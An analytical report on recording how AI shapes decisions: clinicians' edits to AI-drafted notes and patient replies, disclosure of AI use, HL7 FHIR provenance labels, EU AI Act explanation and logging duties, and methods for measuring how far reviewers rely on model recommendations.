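Some drafts do survive. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) used drafts and edited notes from 30,000 visits between 2023 and 2026. Several of them work at Abridge, which sells an AI scribe. The company has a commercial reason to keep both versions, since clinicians' corrections could help train a better model. But the data are de-identified, so Lind's patient could hardly use them to find her own draft. Guo and colleagues list retention among the unsettled legal questions about these tools.

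Signing a note in the software normally closes it, adds the clinician's name and the time, and means that later corrections appear as dated additions. Legally, the signer adopts the text as their own. Under Medicare's manual for the contractors who review claims, the clinician's signature affirms that the note adequately documents the care. Abridge, which supplies drafting software, similarly writes that the note "ultimately belongs to the clinician".

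If Lind overlooks the transplant, she signs a false history. Her patient might notice the error when reading the note online, but would reasonably assume that Lind had misheard.

### How much clinicians change

Clinicians often change the medical content of drafts as well as the wording. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes by 73 clinicians and examined 713 edited passages. Of these, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. A passage could fall into several categories. One clinician corrected a meaningless dose of an epilepsy drug, "Keppra one pump BID", to "Keppra 500 mg BID".

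The sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it cannot show how often they sign a draft unchanged. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of the University of California's health system, analysed 62,811 note sections. On average, clinicians removed 3.4 of the model's sentences per section, reworded 0.8 and added 2.6 new ones. The researchers' software counted a heavily rewritten sentence as one removal and one addition, so some of the removals and additions were rewordings.

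Zhou and colleagues focused mainly on how certain the notes sounded. In the text they reworded, clinicians added a hedging term such as "likely" to 4,803 sections that had none, and removed all hedging from 3,135. Their most common substitution was replacing "likely" with "possibly".

The interviews suggest two reasons for this. One is that drafts can overstate what the doctor said. A clinician complained of saying "possibly" and finding that "the AI writes it as if it's definitive". Another had ordered tests to confirm a diagnosis, and the draft recorded it as confirmed. The other reason is that clinicians hedge to protect themselves, for example by writing "low suspicion for lupus" where they might have written that the patient did not have it.

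Comparing the model's draft with the signed note would show that Lind had softened a diagnosis, but not why. A patient's lawyer could attribute the change to the less flattering reason, which gives hospitals a motive to delete drafts, similar to the one they have for deleting a model's marks on a scan.

Clinicians also differ widely around these averages. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), which covers 71,173 pairs of drafts and final sections, suggests that some clinicians systematically restructure the drafts while others accept them with minimal changes.

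The amount of editing is a poor measure of how much the clinician contributed. A doctor may check every line of a good draft and change nothing, or change a lot without improving it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested this by having an AI system interview actors playing patients and write notes that supervising doctors could edit. The doctors edited often, mainly to shorten the text. Independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of the diagnoses or management plans.

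The content of the edits is more informative. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes in their data contain at least one change that the model's inputs do not support. A clinician might add a recent laboratory result, or something the patient said after the recording stopped. Jeong and colleagues treat these edits as a hazard, because a model trained on them could learn to invent results. The edits are also unusually good evidence of who contributed what, since the clinician must have supplied the information the model did not have.

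Careful checking also takes time. *For the record*, a 2026 review of these tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports modest time savings at several health systems. Doctors can save more time by checking the drafts less carefully.

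### Errors in drafted replies to patients

Models also draft replies to messages that patients send through a patient portal (a hospital's website or app). The clinician can start from the draft or from an empty reply, and either way the reply goes out under the clinician's name.

A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch mistakes in these drafts. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained significant errors. One misspelt a medication name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

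In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the four erroneous drafts. Each was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors (seven to nine people) sent each erroneous draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four doctors per draft must have edited it without correcting the error. A log showing that a doctor edited a message is therefore weak evidence that the doctor checked its medical content.

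The doctors did not answer the same messages without drafts, so the simulation cannot show how many of these mistakes they would have made alone. They also knew that no real patient was waiting for an answer. But the ketoacidosis case, where 15 of the 20 doctors missed the omission, suggests a difficulty that *For the record* also notes. Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because the doctor has to know already what should be there.

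In real use, clinicians ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) tracked 75 healthcare staff at a New York health system through audit logs and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. The system produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in live pilots and a near-universal need for edits.

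The New York logs show that a hospital can record whether a reply began as a draft, but they cannot show whether a clinician read the draft, closed it and wrote much the same reply.

Use may be low partly because correcting a bad draft is slow. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. The researchers compared AI-generated replies with real ones and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply themselves.

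### Why a clinician might not mention the model

If the software does not mark a note as AI-drafted, Lind has to decide whether to say so herself, and she has a personal reason not to. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) asked 276 clinicians to rate a doctor treating a patient with diabetes. Each clinician read one of three randomly assigned descriptions and gave ratings from 1 to 7.

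| How the doctor used generative AI | Clinical skill | Overall competence |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| To verify a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| As the main tool for deciding | 3.79 | 3.71 |

The first and last rows differ in clinical skill by about one and a half standard deviations, which is a very large gap. Using AI only to verify a decision still lowered the doctor's score by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. On average, participants rated the technology itself slightly above the middle of the scale for improving accuracy, so they were not hostile to it.

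The participants were volunteers from two Johns Hopkins hospitals in the summer of 2024, and opinions may have changed since. The descriptions were also about making decisions with AI, so Lind would probably lose much less respect for using a scribe that her hospital had bought for everyone.

The trust penalty for disclosing AI use also appears outside medicine. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three of the results: trust fell by 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, by 18% when investors saw a firm disclose AI use in its advertisements, and by 20% when graphic designers told their clients they had used AI. Saying that a person had reviewed the output, or that AI had only done the proofreading, did not prevent the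 fall. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it.

Whether disclosing AI use preserves more trust than concealing it therefore depends on the chance of being caught. If disclosure reduces people's trust in a professional by 16% and exposure would reduce it by 30% (an invented figure), concealment has the smaller expected loss of trust whenever the chance of exposure is below about 53%. For a signed note with no trace of the model, that chance is probably very small. Schilke and Reimann warn in their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, that the penalty for disclosure can encourage concealment. They attribute part of the penalty to AI use seeming unusual, so it may shrink as AI becomes ordinary.

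Patients may react similarly. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a British experiment on consent to surgery. When participants believed that an AI had handled the conversation, 59.5% were satisfied, compared with more than 93% when the researchers attributed the same conversation to a junior doctor or a surgeon.

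A brief disclosure may reduce trust less than a detailed one. In an experiment on news articles, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that trust fell when readers saw a detailed account of how the writer had used AI, but not when they saw a one-line notice. Yet about two-thirds of the readers preferred the detailed version. Patients may react differently from news readers, but these results suggest putting a short label on a clinical note and keeping the details one click away.

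Labels from the hospital's software don't help if a clinician uses a tool that the hospital doesn't know about. Lind could paste her rough notes into a chatbot on her own phone and type the result into the record. The hospital would then have no draft, model version or log of the exchange, and the signed note would look as if she had written it herself. The chatbot company might have a copy, but it would be under Lind's personal account.

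It is hard to know how many clinicians draft notes with unapproved chatbots, partly because those who do have reasons to keep quiet. Schilke and Reimann cite recent surveys in which 20% to 40% of Americans regularly used AI at work, and note that many people do not reveal it. Those figures cover all occupations and include approved tools. Koliou and colleagues advise against entering identifiable patient information into unapproved chatbots, to protect privacy, and the lack of a log is another reason not to.

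### Labels and provenance entries

The most developed technical proposal for marking AI-written content comes from HL7, which sets standards for health data. Its FHIR standard lets different hospitals' software exchange records as small units called resources, such as a laboratory result or a diagnostic report. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* adds two ways to show that AI influenced a resource.

The first is a label, the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), which every AI-influenced resource that follows the guide must carry. HL7 puts the label among the security tags, which occupy the same place in every resource, so software can find it in any type of record. A hospital can also label a single element, such as one conclusion in a report.

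The second is a provenance entry, a separate resource describing where the information came from. It can identify the model, its input and its output, and link to a model card, a form of model documentation. For Lind's note, an invented entry in plain words might read:

> **Applies to:** history section of the visit note, 3 December 2026
> **Label on that section:** AI asserted
> **Drafted by:** the clinic's AI scribe, version 4.1
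> **Input:** transcript of the visit
> **Output:** the original draft, saved separately
> **Reviewed by:** Dr Lind, 11:42

With this entry, an investigator could see that the draft mentioned the transplant and that Lind had not removed it. The transcript would show whose transplant it was. If the hospital had saved only the label, the investigator would know that AI had influenced the section but could not tell whether the mistake was the model's or Lind's.

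The guide always requires the label but does not always require the provenance entry. A provenance entry points to the resource it describes, so someone who opens the note may not realise that one exists. *AI use transparency in healthcare* (2025) explains that the label can serve as a hint to search for one.

The same label could also appear on a section that Lind rewrote almost completely and on one that she signed unread. If most notes in a hospital eventually begin as model drafts, the label will distinguish very few of them.

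Adoption seems to be at an early stage. HL7 put the guide to a member ballot as a standard for trial use in January 2026, and its continuously updated working version is "not an authorized publication". Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (August 2026) describes one developer who is applying the guide, Malte Sussdorff of the German firm cognovis. He was already saving provenance entries for information that a model extracts from speech and a doctor approves, and during a call about the guide he decided to add the label too. His web application will show an "AI assisted" tag beside each affected field, and clicking the tag will open the provenance entry.

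Sussdorff estimated the work at about an hour of setup with an AI agent and a day of implementation. A large hospital's record system would be much harder to change, but the estimate suggests that writing the code is not the main obstacle.

### The comparison with scribes, trainees and templates

A doctor could object that doctors have always signed words they did not write. Human scribes type notes during visits, trainees write them for senior doctors, and templates fill in standard phrases. The senior doctor reads the result, signs it and takes responsibility for it. Medicare's manual does not require the scribe to sign. On this view, an AI scribe is a cheaper typist, so it doesn't need a provenance entry either.

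This is right as an account of responsibility, because Lind must answer for the false transplant whether a person or a model put it in the note. Human review also works reasonably well in some settings. *For the record* cites evidence that review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

The comparison with templates is weaker when it comes to what a reader can learn from the signed note. Anyone who has the template can see which phrases came from it, but a model writes new sentences each time, and they can pass for a doctor's. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises one experiment in which healthcare professionals correctly identified AI-written replies to patients 73% of the time, but doctors' replies only 50% of the time.

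An AI scribe may also do more than take dictation. The Irvine clinicians described drafts that turned a passing keyword into a separate diagnosis or split one condition into several. Proposing diagnoses is a trainee's job, and a trainee normally signs the note before the senior doctor countersigns it. The closest human comparison therefore supports recording the model's part. An investigator would be better off with a trainee than with a model, though, because a trainee can explain what they heard and why they wrote it. Under Ye's test of ownership, Lind would have to be able to defend the diagnosis herself.

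The quality of AI drafts does not yet justify checking them less than a person's. *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes* reports a 2026 study by the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. The study compared notes that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote from recordings of standardised visits, and the AI notes were consistently worse. It did not test professional human scribes, so it cannot show whether replacing a scribe with software makes a doctor's notes better or worse.

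AI scribes could leave better evidence of how a note was written than human scribes, who rarely leave a recording, a transcript and an untouched first draft. A hospital that kept all three could establish exactly how the transplant got into the note, which would usually be impossible if a person had typed it. Patients might reasonably object to a hospital keeping recordings of their visits for years, but the draft alone would answer many of the same questions.

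The difference in scale is the best reason to record at least the model's version. A careless human scribe affects the notes of a few doctors, but a faulty update to a tool like the one at Vanderbilt could put the same kind of mistake into the notes of thousands of clinicians within days. If each note identifies the version that drafted it, the hospital can find the affected patients and correct their records without searching every signed note.

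## The EU AI Act's right to an explanation and its delayed duty to keep logs

Dr Lind's patient could find out what the model wrote only if the hospital had chosen to keep the draft and show it to her. Since 2 August 2026, Article 86 of the EU AI Act has given some people a right to ask what part an AI system played in a decision about them. But the Act's duty to keep logs, which could help an institution answer accurately, does not start until 2 December 2027.

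### Who can ask, and for what

According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person has this right if four conditions hold:

- An organisation took the decision "on the basis of the output" of an AI system.
- The system is high-risk and appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. Safety systems for critical infrastructure are on the list, but Article 86 excludes them.
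- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The last condition is easy to meet because it depends on the person's own opinion.

The person asks the deployer, the organisation using the system, for the explanation, so a refused borrower asks the bank. Under Article 86, the provider, which developed the system, does not have to give an explanation, even though it usually knows more about how the system works.

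The bank must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. "Role" could mean the system's usual place in the bank's procedure or its part in the particular decision. Under the first reading, the bank could send every applicant the same paragraph. The second seems better because the article's title refers to individual decisions. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) takes the role to be where the output entered the procedure and how far it determined the decision, and finds no duty to explain how the system produced its output.

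The words "on the basis of the output" could also make the right hard to use. A bank might argue that the right does not apply because its loan officer relied on the rest of the file and barely looked at the score. UnitedHealth says something similar about nH Predict. If the file names only the officer, it supports the bank's account, and the applicant has no evidence against it. The applicant may therefore need evidence of the model's influence just to establish the right to ask about it.

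Someone who thinks a bank has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, as the law firm Steptoe notes.

### Which banking, insurance and medical uses are covered

*Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, identifies the Annex III entries that matter most to banks and insurers: assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gives the same uses as examples in its consumer manual on Article 86. Annex III also includes some public services and emergency care.

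| Use of AI | Does Article 86 cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person who applies for a loan | Yes | Annex III lists it |
| Detecting financial fraud | No | Annex III exempts it |
| Pricing a person's life or health insurance | Yes | Annex III lists it |
| Refusing a claim on private health insurance | Probably not | The insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing |
| Deciding who qualifies for public healthcare services | Yes, if a public authority decides or someone decides for it | Annex III lists it |
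| Triage of emergency patients | Yes | Annex III lists it |
| Marking a possible bleed on a scan | Probably not | The system is high-risk as a medical device, under Annex I |
| Drafting a clinical note | Probably not | Annex III does not list it |

The insurance entry leaves a large gap because it covers only risk assessment and pricing, which insurers do when they sell a policy. Cigna's and UnitedHealth's patients complained about what happened later, when they needed care. A private insurer in Europe that used a tool like nH Predict to end coverage would probably not have to give the patient an explanation under Article 86.

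A process like PxDx might not count as AI under the Act. Its definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a system that "infers" how to generate its outputs. Comparing codes with a list that people wrote involves no inference in the ordinary sense.

Article 86 generally does not cover AI in medical devices either, because it applies only to high-risk systems whose use is listed in Annex III. Systems can also be high-risk under the Act because they are products, or safety parts of products, that need outside assessment under the safety laws in Annex I. The model that marked Maria Costa's scan would normally belong to this second group. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, tell hospitals to explain an AI system's role to patients who ask, without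 distinguishing between the two groups. That is good practice, but Costa's patient probably could not insist on it under Article 86.

The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, which may clarify some borderline uses.

### The dates in the official text

The logging duty was due to start on the same day as the right to an explanation, until Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections contain the rules on classification, logging, documentation and human oversight. According to the preamble, the EU postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities needed to enforce the rules.

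Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*.

| Duty or right | Start date for credit scoring and other Annex III uses |
|---|---|
| Explaining a decision on request (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Investigating serious incidents (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 |
| Technical documentation, logging and human oversight (Articles 11, 12 and 14) | 2 December 2027 |
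| Keeping the logs (Articles 19 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| Telling people that a system helps to decide about them (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 |

For AI in medical devices, the postponed duties start on 2 August 2028.

Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require a bank to tell applicants that it uses a scoring system (last row of the table), so many of them will not know that they have a reason to use the right to an explanation.

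Other laws still require some records. Under the GDPR, a borrower can ask for a copy of their personal data, including a score if the bank has kept it. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to keep the information they used to assess a consumer. If the assessment involved automated processing, the consumer can ask the lender to explain it, including its effect on the decision.

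### Systems already in use

It is also doubtful whether Article 86 can help anyone yet. Under Article 111(2), as amended in July, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service when Chapter III takes effect only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date. The Act defines "operator" to include deployers. For Annex III systems the date is 2 December 2027, so the exemption, read literally, would excuse a bank from explaining decisions based on any scoring system it uses in December 2026.

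That reading would leave Article 86 in force for sixteen months with almost nobody able to rely on it. The legislators could have postponed the article along with the logging rules, but did not. The preamble also discusses the exemption in terms of selling and certifying products, which has little to do with a bank's duty to explain a refusal. These are good reasons to read the exemption narrowly, but the wording favours the bank, and it is unclear which reading a court would adopt.

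### What the logging rules will require

From December 2027, Article 12 will require the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must capture events relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after selling it, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

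These purposes concern how well the system works, and a provider could meet them with quite different logs. In an invented example, the entry for a refused loan might read "24 November, 10:14, request processed, model version 3.2, no error", which would help an engineer find a fault but would not help the applicant. A more detailed entry might give the application number, the score, the time the loan officer saw the score and the time the officer refused the loan. That entry would help the applicant, but Article 12 does not clearly require it.

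The Act specifies minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for a face in a crowd. The logs must show when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act sets no equivalent minimum for credit scoring or insurance pricing.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A bank that rents its scoring software may control only some of them. Technical documentation must remain available for ten years, so the general description of how a system works can outlast the record of what it did in one case. Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, so a person could ask after the log has been deleted.

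Articles 19 and 26 treat banks and insurers differently. As financial institutions, they keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. They may therefore keep them for much longer than six months, but this does not add to what the logs must contain.

### Human oversight without a record of it

Article 14 will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 will require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

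Together these rules require a reviewer who is able to disagree, but they do not require anyone to record whether the reviewer looked at the file, accepted the output or overrode it. A bank could comply by training its loan officers and giving them a button that rejects the score, even if its records never showed whether anyone had used it.

Remote biometric identification is again the exception, because the log must identify the people who checked a match. In general, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The log would show only that they confirmed it, and they might have done so as quickly as Cigna's doctors allegedly signed refusals. Legislators could have extended this legal duty to log the human check to loan decisions as well.

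### The draft logging standard

Companies might expect a technical standard to fill in the details. A harmonised standard is one that the EU has requested and then cited in its Official Journal. If a provider follows such a standard, authorities presume that the provider complies with the parts of the Act it covers.

The Commission's request, M/613, dates from June 2025. Mahale points out that its logging specification asks only for standards that cover all the elements of Article 12. This refers the standard's drafters back to the Act, which leaves the content of logs to the standard.

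The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have nevertheless written a draft, prEN 18229-1, *AI Trustworthiness Framework, Part 1: Logging*, which was open for formal comment until 20 August 2026. Mahale reports that drafts at this stage are not public, and found no harmonised standard under the Act in the Official Journal by September. The final version could still require a log to link each output to the human decision that followed, although neither the Act nor the request clearly requires this.

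### A refused borrower asks in December 2026

Anna Keller, a hypothetical borrower, applies to a German bank for €15,000. A scoring system recommends refusal, and a loan officer, M. Vogel, refuses the loan. In December 2026 Keller asks what part the scoring system played. Her file contains one line: "Refused 24 November 2026. Insufficient ability to repay. M. Vogel."

| What Keller wants to know | What the file shows | Where else the bank could look |
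|---|---|---|
| Did a model score my application? | Nothing | The score record |
| What did it recommend? | Nothing | The score record and the cut-off |
| Did Vogel see the score before deciding? | Nothing | The audit log, or Vogel's memory |
| Why did the bank refuse me? | "Insufficient ability to repay" | Vogel's notes and the figures for her income and debts |
| Would Vogel have refused me without the score? | Nothing | A provisional decision that Vogel recorded before seeing the score |

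The bank knows how it generally handles loans, so it could still write: "We use a credit score to support our staff. A loan officer assessed your application and found that your ability to repay was insufficient." Like Dana Reed's notice, this letter would not show how far the officer had relied on the score. It gives little detail about the reason for the refusal, but it might be enough if Article 86 requires only a description of the usual procedure. It would not be enough if the bank must explain the model's role in Keller's own case.

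Even without a perfect log, the bank could give Keller a better explanation. Suppose it still has her score and a credit policy that tells officers to refuse anyone below the cut-off unless they find grounds for an exception. It could then tell her that her score led to the refusal and that Vogel found no grounds for an exception. She would know to check the data behind the score.

If the policy leaves every decision to the officer, the bank would have to ask Vogel. Vogel may remember the application after a few weeks but probably would not after a year, like Costa with an old scan.

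Article 86 probably does not require the bank to answer the last question in the table. But on Mahale's reading, the bank must explain how much the output affected the decision, which is hard to do honestly without some idea of what Vogel would have done alone.

### Mahale's criticism and the best reply

Mahale argues that the EU has created a right to an explanation without requiring anyone to keep a record that could support the explanation. The Act also requires providers to investigate the causes of serious incidents, which can include breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Before informing the authorities, providers may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But the Act does not specify what records should be available to the investigators.

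Mahale expects the problem to continue after December 2027. The technical documentation must describe how a system's components fit together, but providers write it before the system goes on sale. The logs will record events, but a provider can log enough to monitor risk and still be unable to establish what determined a disputed decision. Authorities will be able to demand the logs, but the provider will largely have chosen how detailed they are.

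Mahale is mainly concerned with finding the step that caused the outcome in agentic systems, where several model calls and searches lead to one decision, but does not claim that Article 86 requires that level of detail. The criticism of the logs applies equally to separating the model's part in a decision from Vogel's.

The best reply is that a duty to explain already gives the bank a reason to keep whatever it needs to do so. If Keller's bank says it doesn't know what the model did, it has not given a clear and meaningful explanation, and the lack of a separate logging duty doesn't excuse that.

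Banks also have existing duties that Mahale's argument largely leaves out. Besides the rules on consumer credit, the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires banks that calculate capital with their own models to record when staff override a model's rating and who was responsible. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore considers it relevant only when a person cannot get an explanation under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Mahale acknowledges not having analysed how Article 86 interacts with the GDPR. In Keller's case, the Consumer Credit Directive may give her a better right than Article 86, because that right does not depend on whether the system is high-risk.

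For banks, this reply largely answers the complaint that no duty to keep records is in force, but it is less convincing about what the records contain. The capital rule covers overrides, and Vogel agreed with the model, so there was no override to record. The rule also concerns how a bank rates its loans, so it may not apply to an applicant the bank rejected. A lender can keep every figure it used to assess Keller without noting whether Vogel saw the score first. The reply is even weaker for emergency triage, where neither the credit rules nor the capital rules apply.

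The delay is therefore a smaller problem for Keller than the lack of any rule on what the logs must contain. Even if the logging rules had started on time, her bank could probably have complied with a log that didn't name Vogel. If the Act required credit-scoring logs to identify the person who reviewed the result, as it already does for biometric searches, the log would at least connect the score to the officer.

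## What a record must hold to show the model's influence

A log that put M. Vogel's name beside Anna Keller's score would show who handled her application, but not whether the score changed the decision. To find that out, the bank would need to know what Vogel would have decided without the score. Looking at many files does not help if they all lack this information.

### One thousand loan applications

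Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications, and its model recommends refusing 300 and approving 700. The bank's reviewers refuse 285 of the 300 and 5 of the 700, or 290 in total. They approve the other 695 of the 700, so their decisions match the model's recommendations in 980 of the 1,000 cases.

These figures fit two possible worlds. In world A, the reviewers are independent and would have refused the same 290 people without seeing a recommendation. In world B, the model influences the reviewers, who would have refused only 160 people on their own (155 of the 300, and the same 5 others).

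| | World A: independent reviewers | World B: influenced reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the files | 290 | 290 |
| Final decisions that match the model | 980 | 980 |
| Refusals the reviewers would have made unaided | 290 | 160 |
| Unaided judgements that differ from the model | 20 | 150 |
| Differing judgements the reviewers abandoned | 0 | 130 |

The ordinary record contains only the first two rows, so it is identical in both worlds. Three measures describe what is going on:

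- **The agreement rate** is the share of final decisions that match the model output. It is 98% in both worlds.
- **The switching rate** is the share of differing unaided judgements that reviewers abandon in favour of the model output. It is 0 of 20 for the independent reviewers and 130 of 150, or 87%, for the influenced ones.
- **The counterfactual contribution** is the difference the output made to the decisions. It is zero for the independent reviewers. For the influenced ones it is 130 refusals, which is 45% of all the refusals.

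*Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people rely on AI advice, calls the first two measures "agreement fraction" and "switch fraction". The switching rate leaves out cases where the person agreed with the model from the start, because those cases give little evidence about reliance. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants whose first answer matched the AI's almost never changed it.

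The rate at which people's final answers agree with AI advice can differ a lot from the rate at which they switch to it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested people who received advice from several AI systems. In one task, when all the systems agreed, participants' final answers matched the advice 94% of the time, but participants switched in 67% of the cases where they had first disagreed. In one condition where the systems were divided, agreement was 85% and switching fell to 38%.

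Many decisions are about amounts, and a yes-or-no measure can't show how far a model shifted them. If an underwriter would lend $10,000, the model suggests $6,000 and the underwriter settles on $8,000, the underwriter has moved halfway to the model's figure. This fraction is called the weight of advice. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), it averaged 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. A bank that recorded only "approved" could not measure this influence.

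### Recording a first judgement

The most direct way to tell whether a recommendation influenced a reviewer's decision is to have the reviewer enter a provisional decision before the software displays the recommendation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes in its definition of reliance that this provisional decision is available.

The bank needs first judgements on only a random sample of applications. In a sample of 100, the influenced reviewers would initially disagree with the model about 15 times, and the independent ones about twice. The ordinary record already shows that reviewers' final decisions differ from the model's recommendation in 2% of cases, so an initial disagreement rate of 15% would be a strong sign that the recommendation was changing their minds.

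However, a low switching rate is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, report a four-month trial at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses. They randomly assigned each application in eight branches to one of three procedures: the credit committee never saw a credit score, saw it from the start, or saw it only after making an interim decision.

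Committees almost never changed an interim decision after seeing the score, but having a score did affect whether they reached a decision. Without one, they failed to decide on 11% of applications, and passed them to a manager or sent the loan officer back for more information. Having a score cut that figure by more than 40%. In the group that made interim decisions, three-quarters of the improvement came before anyone had seen the score.

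Paravisini and Schoar conclude that expecting the score, which their supervisor could also see, gave committee members a reason to make better use of what they already knew. The trial is poor evidence about refusals, because it measured whether committees reached a decision and they refused very few of the applications they decided. But it shows that a model can influence people who never switch their decisions.

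A high switching rate can also mislead. A reviewer who knows that a recommendation is coming may enter any first answer to get past the screen, then read the file properly. The bank would count any change from that first answer as an abandoned judgement, even though the answer was only a placeholder.

### Withholding the output at random

The bank could avoid this problem by hiding the recommendation on a random half of the applications, so that the reviewer's own judgement is the actual decision. The influenced reviewers would refuse about 29% of applicants when they saw the recommendation and 16% when they didn't, while the independent reviewers would refuse about 29% in both halves. With 500 applications in each half, the margin of error on the 13-point difference is about 5 percentage points.

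When the bank hides the model's recommendation from reviewers, it must still run the model and save the recommendation. It can then look only at applicants the model would refuse. The influenced reviewers refuse 95% of these applicants when they see the recommendation and 52% when they do not.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) points out that such a trial is possible even where the law requires a human to decide, because a human still makes the decision. Researchers have run one with a judge deciding whether to release defendants before trial.

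Hiding the recommendation also helps show whether the model's influence is good, which none of the measures does. The 130 extra refusals may have kept the bank from lending to people who could not repay, but the bank normally never finds out. When the recommendation is hidden, reviewers approve some applicants the model would have refused, and the bank can see whether they repay.

Reviewers may come to trust the model more the longer they use it. A reviewer who sees its recommendation on only half of the applications will then develop this trust more slowly than one who sees it every time, so the trial will underestimate the effect of using the model everywhere. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) show in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that randomising case by case gives biased estimates under three simple patterns of change with experience: growing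 automation bias, growing fatigue with alerts, and gradually learning when to trust the model. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with the effects of repeated exposure.

They propose randomising the reviewers instead. Some would always see the model's output, some would never see it, and the rest would start or stop seeing it at different times. The bank could then estimate separately how reviewers' decisions change when they first get the model, as they get used to it, and after they lose it. This takes a lot of staff, because with 12 time periods the bank would need at least 24 reviewers to have one for each pattern.

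The Polish colonoscopy study suggested that reviewers who lose a model may decide differently from those who never had one. A bank that says its model changed 130 decisions should therefore say which of these groups it compared against.

### From the group to one applicant

None of this shows whether the model's recommendation changed the decision about a particular person. Suppose the influenced reviewers refuse Dana Reed, one of the 285 people the model also recommended refusing. The bank estimates from the trial that the recommendation added 130 of the 300 refusals.

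If the recommendation only ever turned approvals into refusals, it changed the result for 130 of the 285, so the chance that it changed Reed's is 46%. But it may also have turned some refusals into approvals, for example when a reviewer was irritated by it and decided the other way. If it did so 15 times, it must have turned 145 approvals into refusals to produce the same totals, and Reed's chance would be 51%. A court asking whether the model more likely than not made the difference could therefore decide either way on the same data.

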